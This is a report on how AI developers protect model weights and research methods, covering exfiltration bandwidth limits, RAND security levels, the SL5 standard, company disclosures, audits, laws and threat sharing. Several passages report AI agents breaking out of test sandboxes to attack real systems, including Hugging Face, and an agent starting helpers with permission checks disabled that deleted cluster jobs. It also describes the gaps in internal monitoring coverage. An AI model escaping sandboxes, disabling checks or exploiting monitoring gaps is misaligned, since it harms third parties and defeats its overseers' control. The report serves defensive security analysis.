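A limit on outgoing data can work even if the defender never notices the attack. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on text compression, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The limit has to cover every way out, including drives that people carry through the door.

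The time needed for a theft is the size of the file divided by the speed at which data can leave. Two terabytes is 2 trillion bytes, so at a million bytes (1 megabyte) a second the transfer takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A lower limit makes an enormous difference to the theft of weights, but not to the theft of a document:

| Stolen file | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
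| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, 2 terabytes | About 23 days | About 6.3 years |
| Research document, 10 megabytes | 10 seconds | About 17 minutes |

A model stolen over 6.3 years would probably be obsolete before the thief had all of it. Good monitoring can have the same effect as a strict limit. If the limit is 1 megabyte a second but a thief uses only 1 per cent of it for fear of discovery, the theft also takes 6.3 years.

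The number of copies also matters. If a developer keeps the same weights in four data centres with a separate limit on each, a thief who gets into all four can take a quarter of the file from each, which cuts the time needed from 23 days to about six.

The developer cannot set the limit below what legitimate users need. A token is about four characters of English, so a limit of 10 kilobytes a second allows roughly 2,500 tokens of plain text a second. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a popular chatbot. A service that sends a million tokens a second would need about 4 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use that whole allowance would have 2 terabytes in less than six days.

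Compression can help the defender, because ordinary text usually shrinks more than weights do. If the popular chatbot compressed its answers to a tenth of their size and lowered its upload limit to match, the theft would take about 58 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one. The weaker model would send it short questions and write the full answer for the customer, so very little data would need to leave the better-protected machine. Thieves can also compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes theft easier, but still counts upload limits among the most effective defences.

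The experts in RAND's study disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful. Both groups could be right about different systems, because a strict limit interferes much less with a model that a few hundred employees use than with one that has millions of customers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes limits on outgoing data as a strong guarantee and notes that Anthropic uses them. It also recommends that the server send messages only in reply to requests. Malicious software on the server could not then send data out on its own. Someone outside would have to keep requesting it, which would give investigators an account to trace.

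### Why methods need a different defence

A data limit is almost useless for protecting an algorithmic insight, because even the slower connection could carry a 5-kilobyte summary of a training method in half a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore adapted the 2024 scheme to cover methods. They kept the five grades of attacker and asked their 20 specialists to judge the techniques again. Most of the specialists' input came through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025.

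Six of the 44 techniques on their list are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an idea out of an employee in conversation, and exploiting what former employees know. The specialists thought that even OC1 amateurs could use several of the others, such as finding a password left exposed, which depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

The study sets out five insight security levels (ISL), which add to the protections for weights at the same level. The main difference is the use of compartments, which are groups of people and files that a company separates from the rest so that a spy hired into one cannot read what is in the others.

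| Level | How the company separates its secrets | Examples of other measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISL1 | No special separation | Software that detects intrusions |
| ISL2 | Teams informally share research only with people who need it | Security training, procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and lists of authorised people | No personal devices or removable drives, controls on copying text and taking screenshots |
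| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment | Soundproof and shielded rooms, travel rules, false documents that help to identify a leaker |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one top compartment | No remote work, living quarters on site |

Linwei Ding's thefts show what the middle levels might achieve. The ISL3 controls on copying text could have stopped him from pasting Google's documents into a notes program. At ISL4, the operating system tracks sensitive files, which might have exposed the PDFs he made from the notes. Ding could still have photographed his screen unless Google had banned phones from the room, as ISL4 requires for sensitive research areas.

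A developer can protect its weights and methods at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights against leading intelligence agencies (level 4) but its methods only against opportunistic professionals (level 2), because it thinks states are more likely to want the weights. This saves money and spares researchers many restrictions. But it would be a poor choice if the most likely thief were a competitor.

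### A standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level's list of goals into specifications engineers can use. Security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators contributed to its draft. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, with 43 controls in ten families. They adapted the controls from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue that many high-security organisations already follow.

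The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but is not asking them to work under those conditions now. They would prepare first, then switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding that a model needed it. The draft therefore focuses on work that takes years and leaves most ordinary security controls to later versions.

The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research without people. It predicts that a model will then be worth more for internal research than as a product for customers. The developer would build a network with no outside connections and keep the computers that hold the weights in smaller areas with stricter security, called weight enclaves. Programs would run in an enclave only after engineers had tested and digitally signed them, and nobody could write and run code there interactively.

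Much of the research would take place outside the enclaves, on the wider isolated network. A powerful model in an enclave could devise an experiment and send out a short plan, and a less capable model on the wider network could write the code and run it. The plan would use little of the enclave's data allowance, and a faulty experiment could not touch the weights directly.

Thiergart and colleagues identify several things that a developer has to start years ahead:

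- Buildings. The secure rooms need unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding, alarms, and entrances with two interlocking doors. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them.
- Chips. Engineers must add the security features before the manufacturer finalises the design, so the developer has to negotiate with chip companies while they are still planning the product.
- People. The developer needs investigators, legal advice on monitoring employees, and enough vetted staff to run the secure rooms in pairs.
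- Suppliers. The developer has to find trustworthy manufacturers, write its requirements into their contracts and make sure that they impose the same requirements on their own suppliers.

The draft requires a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave but does not set the most important number, the limit itself, because the right figure depends on the model's size and how long the developer wants a theft to take. The rule also assumes that the weights are much larger than the answers the model has to send out. If that stops being true, developers will need another control.

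The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large updates. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires couriers to carry large transfers on encrypted drives. It suggests, speculatively, that some types of training might work with one such exchange a day.

It is also unclear who could confirm that a developer had met the standard. The company's own security chief would certify its secure rooms, whereas government agencies accredit the equivalent rooms for classified work. The authors ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. They also doubt whether privacy laws in California and Illinois allow the monitoring they propose.

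The draft treats a misbehaving AI model as a kind of insider but has no measures specifically for that threat. According to the draft, many defences against states should also work against models, and more detail is planned for later versions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months after the draft came out, which makes the gap more urgent than it may have seemed in March.

### Can the estimates be trusted?

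The scores behind the security levels in RAND's study are expert opinions, and the experts disagreed most on the questions where their opinions matter most. They largely agreed about amateurs, criminals and ordinary hacking, but differed widely over spies, physical intrusion, supply chains and what the most capable states can do. Some said SL3 would be enough to stop everybody, while others said no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation.

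The researchers defend the use of expert judgement by arguing that public cases understate what states can do. Many of the national security specialists said that most of the top-level attacks they knew about had never become public. This is a good reason to consult people with access to secrets, but it also means outsiders cannot check what those people say.

Professional background seems to have influenced the answers. Some of the cybersecurity specialists Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted questioned whether soundproofing and shielding were worth the money, while most of the intelligence specialists considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may have seen attacks that the others had not. They may also be used to agencies that can afford such measures and do not have to release a product.

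The later documents share contributors with the first, so they do not independently confirm it. Sella Nevo worked on both RAND studies and on *AI Security Priorities*. Three security executives whom RAND thanked in 2024, Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, also contributed to the SL5 standard. Commercial interests are also a concern because *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers. The three disclosed that some of their recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and independent reviewers looked for signs of bias.

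Developers could test the lower levels directly. RAND's definition of an outside OC3 attack amounts to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million. A large AI company could hire such a team to attack its own SL3 system. No company could test SL5 this way, because it would have to hire 1,000 people with secret techniques and a state's power to intercept communications. The estimates for SL5 will therefore remain much less certain than those for SL3.

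### Is it worth the cost if a state can still get in?

RAND accepts that a determined and capable state can defeat any internet-connected system built from standard products. Better security still helps. If only an OC5 operation can succeed against a developer, a state has to make the theft one of its few top priorities, and the developer is safe from a much larger number of lesser attackers.

High costs deter states only up to a point. A state that has already developed a hacking tool for one operation can reuse it cheaply in another, so the cost of building the tool overstates the cost of the next attack. But reuse increases the risk that the tool will be discovered, and several independent layers of defence force the attacker to take that risk more than once.

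The harm to research is harder to dismiss. Thiergart (2025) supports SL5 and co-leads its Task Force, but said in a conference talk, *Security*, that the strict compartments typical of US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity prohibitively. She thought US security clearances were too slow for the industry. Many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and she doubted that companies could replace them or persuade leading engineers to move to remote data centres in the desert.

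The draft standard addresses some of them. It allows offices in cities such as San Francisco to connect to the isolated network if they meet the same physical requirements. It replaces government clearances with private vetting, but leaves open whether this will be enough and how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard. It also applies the strictest rules only to enclaves, so most experiments can continue elsewhere. Researchers who study a model's internal workings would benefit least, because they need the weights themselves and could no longer try out code on them as they go.

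Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that their specialists mostly agreed about the facts of this trade-off. Those who wanted strong protection admitted it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense did not deny the threat. They disagreed about whether particular secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption. A company might reasonably accept SL5 conditions for a model that could automate AI research but refuse them for an ordinary chatbot.

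Isolation would also cost a developer revenue. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could answer any requests under SL5, and the later draft allows only internal use on its isolated network. RAND suggested developing sealed hardware that could serve customers without exposing the weights, but said in 2024 that this still needed research. Until such hardware exists, a developer that wants to sell access to its best model has to keep a copy reachable from the internet.

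## Company disclosures and outside assessments: how secure developers are today

Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that neither it nor any other leading AI developer can reliably stop a state that attacks with a chain of previously unknown software flaws. Most of what the public knows about developers' security comes from documents like this one, in which a company describes its own defences.

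### Which thieves Anthropic plans for

Anthropic protects its most capable models with a set of measures called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is that interprets the company's report, the measures are meant to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new methods of attack.

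Anthropic widened its exclusion for insiders in May 2025, the month it first released a model under ASL-3. A footnote in its safety policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) counted an insider as sophisticated if that person had access to systems that process the weights, or could request it. The exclusion therefore applied to the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 has a similar name but is stricter than ASL-3 because it also covers insiders.

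The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including a limit on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can open the weights, a ban on unapproved programs, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Many of RAND's experts would approve of the list. But rud.is points out that Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify the six. Readers cannot tell, for example, whether the limit on outgoing data covers every way out of the data centre.

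Anthropic expects security to get harder. It is adding computers at several cloud providers, some with less mature security than others, and it thinks attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. It also thinks its success against distillation could encourage theft of the weights, since competitors may turn to it if customer checks and altered answers make Claude harder to copy through the public service.

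### What triggers stronger protection

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, contained a promise to stop. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 it replaced this with two lists, one of things it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of things it thinks the whole industry should do. These are the main entries on security in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

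| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
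| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central records of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, plus controls that bind even the chief executive |

A model would reach the last row if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if automation plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress.

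Anthropic says it won't commit to the right-hand column unilaterally because, if one careful developer stopped to build better defences while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. This is a serious argument, but the refusal makes the policy a weaker guarantee about the weights, because a thief who steals a dangerous model from Anthropic gets the same model whatever security its competitors have.

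The company's timeline is also tight. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says that its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to broadly harden its internal systems by 1 July 2027, and even then to complete only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list. It expects to have met most of its goals by the time AI this capable arrives, but that could happen before the hardening is finished.

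The roadmap also shows how far Anthropic is from the isolated networks that the SL5 Task Force describes. In May 2026 the company doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down. It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

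### The other large developers

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta have each set out their own approach to security. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 recommended RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. This is close to Anthropic's advice to the industry, and Google DeepMind likewise presented its levels as recommendations that would work best if other developers adopted them too.

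OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sorted dangerous abilities into two grades, High and Critical. A model graded High needed strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needed them during development as well. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes OpenAI's requirement that safeguards withstand both malicious people and misbehaving models. The requirement does not specify how much money or skill the attackers might have.

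In August 2025 xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, but it made no such claim about states. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its strictest measures for models that could uniquely enable a catastrophe. Meta would stop developing such a model, limit access to a few experts, and protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition leaves Meta a lot of room to reject a defence as too expensive.

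Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. The other four companies' 2025 texts are therefore better evidence of how they approached the problem than of their exact obligations now. None of the four said it could already stop a state's best operatives.

### What changed after the summer of 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking hacking tests in an outside company's sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely, but somebody had mistakenly left its internet connection open. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions against real targets.

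Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence in such tests, namely the correct configuration of the sandbox. It paused the tests and made several changes:

- A program now watches for a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly finds the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
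- Anthropic moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes, and has its own unreleased models search for ways out.
- It asks outside testers to check before each test that the sandbox has no internet access, and to keep the access keys outside it.
- Every prompt must state what the model may attack. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" and avoid "You do not have internet access", because a model that hears the second may conclude that any real website it reaches is part of the simulation.

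In early April, Anthropic had begun a larger effort to protect its own systems. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported the transfer of engineers alongside the changes made after the incidents, but Anthropic says the transfer came months earlier. Anthropic now says it overlooked the tests in this effort, especially those run by outsiders.

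OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the settings would not have prevented the escape. OpenAI's report on the incident set out plans for better security. At the end of August, Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was still planning an outside review by METR. OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI graded Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that grade.

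### How much a developer sees of its own systems

Anthropic's August report gives unusually exact figures for how it monitors its own staff's use of AI. One monitor reads all the reasoning and answers that models produce in common agent programs, but not the prompts. A second, which also sees the prompts, checks 25 per cent of the consequential actions that coding agents take, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. If it picks actions at random from that other traffic, it has about an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one of 100 actions by an agent. According to rud.is, the hacking incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of risk all took place in the traffic checked at the 0.2 per cent rate. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

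Some activity was not monitored at all. One employee, whose AI use was not logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started several helpers with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs running on the cluster. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared; a quietly copied file would have been harder to notice. The company believes the helper was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

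The report also explains how contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. They exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that worked for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights or customer data. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but took much longer to detect it.

Anthropic has also tried to measure its defences against distillation. A small model now paraphrases much of the text that Claude Fable 5 writes between actions, so that a distiller gets less of the original reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, basic models trained on the altered transcripts gained clearly less skill at coding and hacking than models trained on unaltered ones, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get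 round it.

### Scores for the published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' written safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave reasons and quotations for all 780 scores.

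The method assesses whether a framework sets pairs of measurable conditions, so that if a model shows a certain degree of danger, its developer must reach a certain standard of protection or pause. For instance, a framework might require that once a model can carry out a particular type of cyberattack, its weights must be able to withstand a months-long theft attempt by a hired team. A promise of "appropriate" security would score badly because nobody could establish later whether the company had kept it.

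Anthropic came top with 34 per cent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of every company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
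| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

Risk treatment includes defences against the theft of weights, safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The low median there means that most companies had committed to little that an outsider could check. The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, since a company can appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors without new technology. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

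Stelling and colleagues assessed whether each framework contained particular commitments, so a high score does not mean that a company is secure. They acknowledge that companies may not behave as their documents say. A developer that wrote precise rules and ignored them would score higher than one with excellent security and a vague framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which moved its most demanding security standard from its own obligations to its advice for the industry.

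### What an auditor could see

Two proposals from 2026 would give outsiders more information than a published framework does. One of them, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, asks companies to write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. According to Axios, Anthropic also has a stronger system called Model 2 that it has no plans to release, so a rule that required reports only at public launch would not cover it.

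*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers report on the risk from insiders in terms of means, motive and opportunity. Under means, a developer would record how much more harm an employee could do with the internal model than with a public one. Under motive, it would describe how it vets staff and give the number of security violations. Under opportunity, it would count the people with each level of access and describe what it logs. The paper recommends that companies send the details on insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, since a public version could show a malicious employee where to start.

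A confidential report would still be the company's own account. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent specialists should check such claims. The auditors would cover four subjects, including information security, by interviewing staff and examining training processes, internal records, the use of computing power and the models themselves. Unlike a member of the public, an auditor could ask Anthropic for the six missing caveats, compare the list of people approved to open the weights with the logs of who opened them, and find out whether the limit on outgoing data works.

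Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends that the leading developers soon move to level 2, where auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. Auditors at level 4 could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

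Audits bring their own risks. An auditor who knows a developer's weak points becomes another target for spies, so Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping some material on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under strict confidentiality agreements. If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A finding about a network can be out of date within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain business from the proposal, though this doesn't make their description of the gap wrong.

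Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether these conditions are met, although a trust that helps to govern the company can also demand a review. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.1 is still well below the ability of its human researchers. If a model has not reached the threshold, the company can withhold important details about its security without triggering a compulsory review.

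### What the law already requires

The European Union, California and New York have rules that cover the security of models. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Developers that don't sign must show compliance by other means. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

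| Rules | Who they cover | What developers disclose | Leaks they must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories that make the most powerful general-purpose models | Security measures and internal uses of the model, to the EU's AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations; some duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework, and regular summaries of internal risks for the state | Unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
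| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on much the same test | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

California requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights to the state only if the theft leads to an injury or contributes to a catastrophe as the law defines one, which includes certain disasters that cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied all the weights of a leading model the day before would not have to report it until such harm occurred. A report made after the harm would be of little use to other developers that the same thieves might have attacked.

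SB 53's reporting rules are stricter for deception by AI models than for theft by people. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is injured. So if a model used deception to copy its own weights and nobody was injured, the developer might have to report it, but would not have to report a bribed engineer who took the same file.

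Under the EU Code, reporting does not depend on an injury. Signatories also commit to stating which attackers they aim to stop and to protecting against insiders, including models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. But the details go to the AI Office, so the public learns less than regulators do. Like the two state laws, the Code mainly covers models. Google would probably not have had to report Linwei Ding's theft of its chip designs under any of the three, and the same goes for the loss of an unpublished training method.

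The state laws also let each company set its own standard. In California, a large developer must have a framework describing how it secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders and outsiders, and must follow it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that neither state sets a minimum for these frameworks. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

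Illinois also requires developers to undergo audits, starting in 2028. The audits will reveal more about security if auditors can inspect a developer's systems as well as its paperwork. Until 2028, developers in the United States can largely decide how much outsiders may check.

### The limits of self-description

A company's disclosures can be wrong without the company knowing. Anthropic released its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters were not running for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. The gap affected about 50,000 people and lasted eleven months, until April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's public description of the safeguard was wrong for this group, and the company did not know. The setting that turned off the filters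 also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

A company that knows about a failure still chooses how to describe it. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the company had not fully answered questions about the July incidents. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs. The office asked which models and dates these covered, whether the company could now confirm that there had been only three incidents, and whether anyone had warned it beforehand. Outsiders need those answers to judge whether there were few incidents or the search was too limited to find more.

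The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was pleasantly surprised by how many mistakes the company admitted, but he approved only on the assumption that it had not left out the worst. There is some reason to believe it had not, since a company that wanted only to look good would probably not have published the eleven-month gap. But the same openness skews comparisons between developers. Anthropic has the longest public list of security failures partly because it reports them, and a competitor with a shorter list may have better security or may have disclosed less.

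## How firms and governments share information now

US AI developers can warn one another about attacks through one private agreement, and they exchange information with the government through several official channels. Nearly all of this sharing is voluntary, unlike the incident reports that the EU, California and New York require. A company that shares a warning usually hopes to learn something in return, such as whether the same attacker has tried to break into other organisations.

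### Between developers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to exchange information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The FMF had spent the previous year working out with the companies' lawyers and specialists what to include and how to protect the companies legally, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

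- Weaknesses in models. A company might describe a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, or a way of corrupting training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to use or manipulate a model without permission. A company can name suspected attackers, explain their methods and pass on threat indicators, which are pieces of data that help others recognise an attack, such as a network address.
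- Dangerous abilities. A company might report that a new model is unexpectedly good at hacking or at designing weapons.

Most leaks would fall into the "threats" category. A company could presumably use it to warn the others about a phishing email, a suspicious job applicant or a network of fraudulent accounts, but it doesn't have to warn them.

The agreement also limits what a company may do with the information it receives. In an issue brief of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed the permitted uses, which all concern safety or security. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, for example, OpenAI may block the prompt, add it to its tests and write similar prompts to train its own models to refuse. It may not use the information to build a better product. Without this limit, companies would probably share less, because a warning about a dangerous new ability also gives rivals information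 about an unreleased model.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The FMF had also used the agreement to prepare test data and guidance on prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update did not describe any thefts that sharing had prevented, or say how many warnings members had exchanged.

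Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, had found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice. In its update, the FMF reports that members do use the agreement, but this rests only on the word of an organisation that those members support. It remains unclear how often they use it for threats rather than jailbreaks.

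By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to share information about distillation, as the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported. They wanted to detect distillation, identify those responsible and block them. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the FMF declined to comment. People familiar with the work said that uncertainty about antitrust law still limited what the companies would tell one another.

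Distillation fits awkwardly in an agreement about public safety because much of the harm is commercial. The same report cited an estimate by US officials that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, though the source was anonymous and the method is not public. Rivals can more easily discuss a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon, since neither company loses sales by fixing it.

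### Who is outside the agreement

xAI is the most conspicuous absentee. Its Grok models were among the targets that US agencies listed in their September warning about Chinese distillation, according to MeriTalk, yet the company is not an FMF member. Smaller developers are also outside, as are the labelling firms that handle developers' data and routing services such as OpenRouter.

Three of the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are members of the agreement. This should help when a distiller splits its prompts between a developer's own service and a cloud provider's. But the providers' privacy promises to their customers limit what they can share.

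Hugging Face is not a member either. When OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, the agreement probably gave it no private route to OpenAI, the one company that held the agents' records. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Nobody knows whether a shared channel would have shortened that gap, but the case shows that a developer may need to hear from a company that does not build leading models.

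In its February update, the FMF said it planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading developers, and it was still working on this in May. A larger group would see more of each attack, but it would also have more members who might leak a collection of working jailbreaks. It might be safer to give routing services and labelling firms only threat indicators, since they have little use for the rest.

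### From developers to the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's contact point for AI developers, has voluntary agreements with five of them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated their terms with the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI therefore has a direct channel to xAI, while the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) does not.

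Developers mainly give CAISI access to their models, which its staff test before release and sometimes afterwards. For national security tests, a developer may supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers can then measure capabilities that the usual safeguards would block. A thief who gained this access could use those capabilities too, so the tests need good security.

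A developer could also use its contacts at CAISI to report an attempted theft. Meserole told Congress in June that many developers have such voluntary channels with the government, and he wanted officials to strengthen them. He also asked for clear rules on when the government might have to make public what a company had told it in confidence. Until those rules are clear, a company that has just discovered a weakness in its network has good reason not to put anything in writing.

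CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, runs a channel for sharing information about attacks. In 2025 it published a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group through which it plans cyber defence with companies and foreign partners. CISA says the playbook explains how members can report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply to the information, and what the agency will do with reports. Other companies can apply to join. The main legal protection for this kind of sharing has come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing Act), which shields firms that pass on cyber-threat data.

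The playbook covers any organisation's AI system, so both a hospital whose chatbot has been leaking records and a developer whose model weights are at risk could use it. This breadth makes it more useful as a general warning service, but a report about a developer's secrets may get less attention among everything else CISA receives. The agency also had fewer people to read the reports. In February 2026 it was trying to replace staff it had lost, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

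### From the US government to developers

Michael Kratsios signed the White House's memorandum on distillation, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the measures the first major US response to the developers' complaints. In the memorandum he made four promises, as reported in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). The administration would:

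- tell companies more about foreign attempts to distil their models on a large scale
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- work with them on a set of best practices
- look for ways to hold the foreign actors to account.

Kratsios addressed the memorandum to the heads of government departments, so it did not entitle any company to information. It also named no distillers, so a developer that already had the distillers' account records would have learned little from it. Commentators in Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI companies.

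The promise to share more could still be valuable, because intelligence agencies can learn things that account records don't show. A developer may see 500 accounts paying with cards from one bank, while an agency that reads the distiller's messages may know which company ordered the data and which model it plans to train. If the agency passes this on, the developer can tell a commercial reseller from a rival and decide how much effort to put into blocking it.

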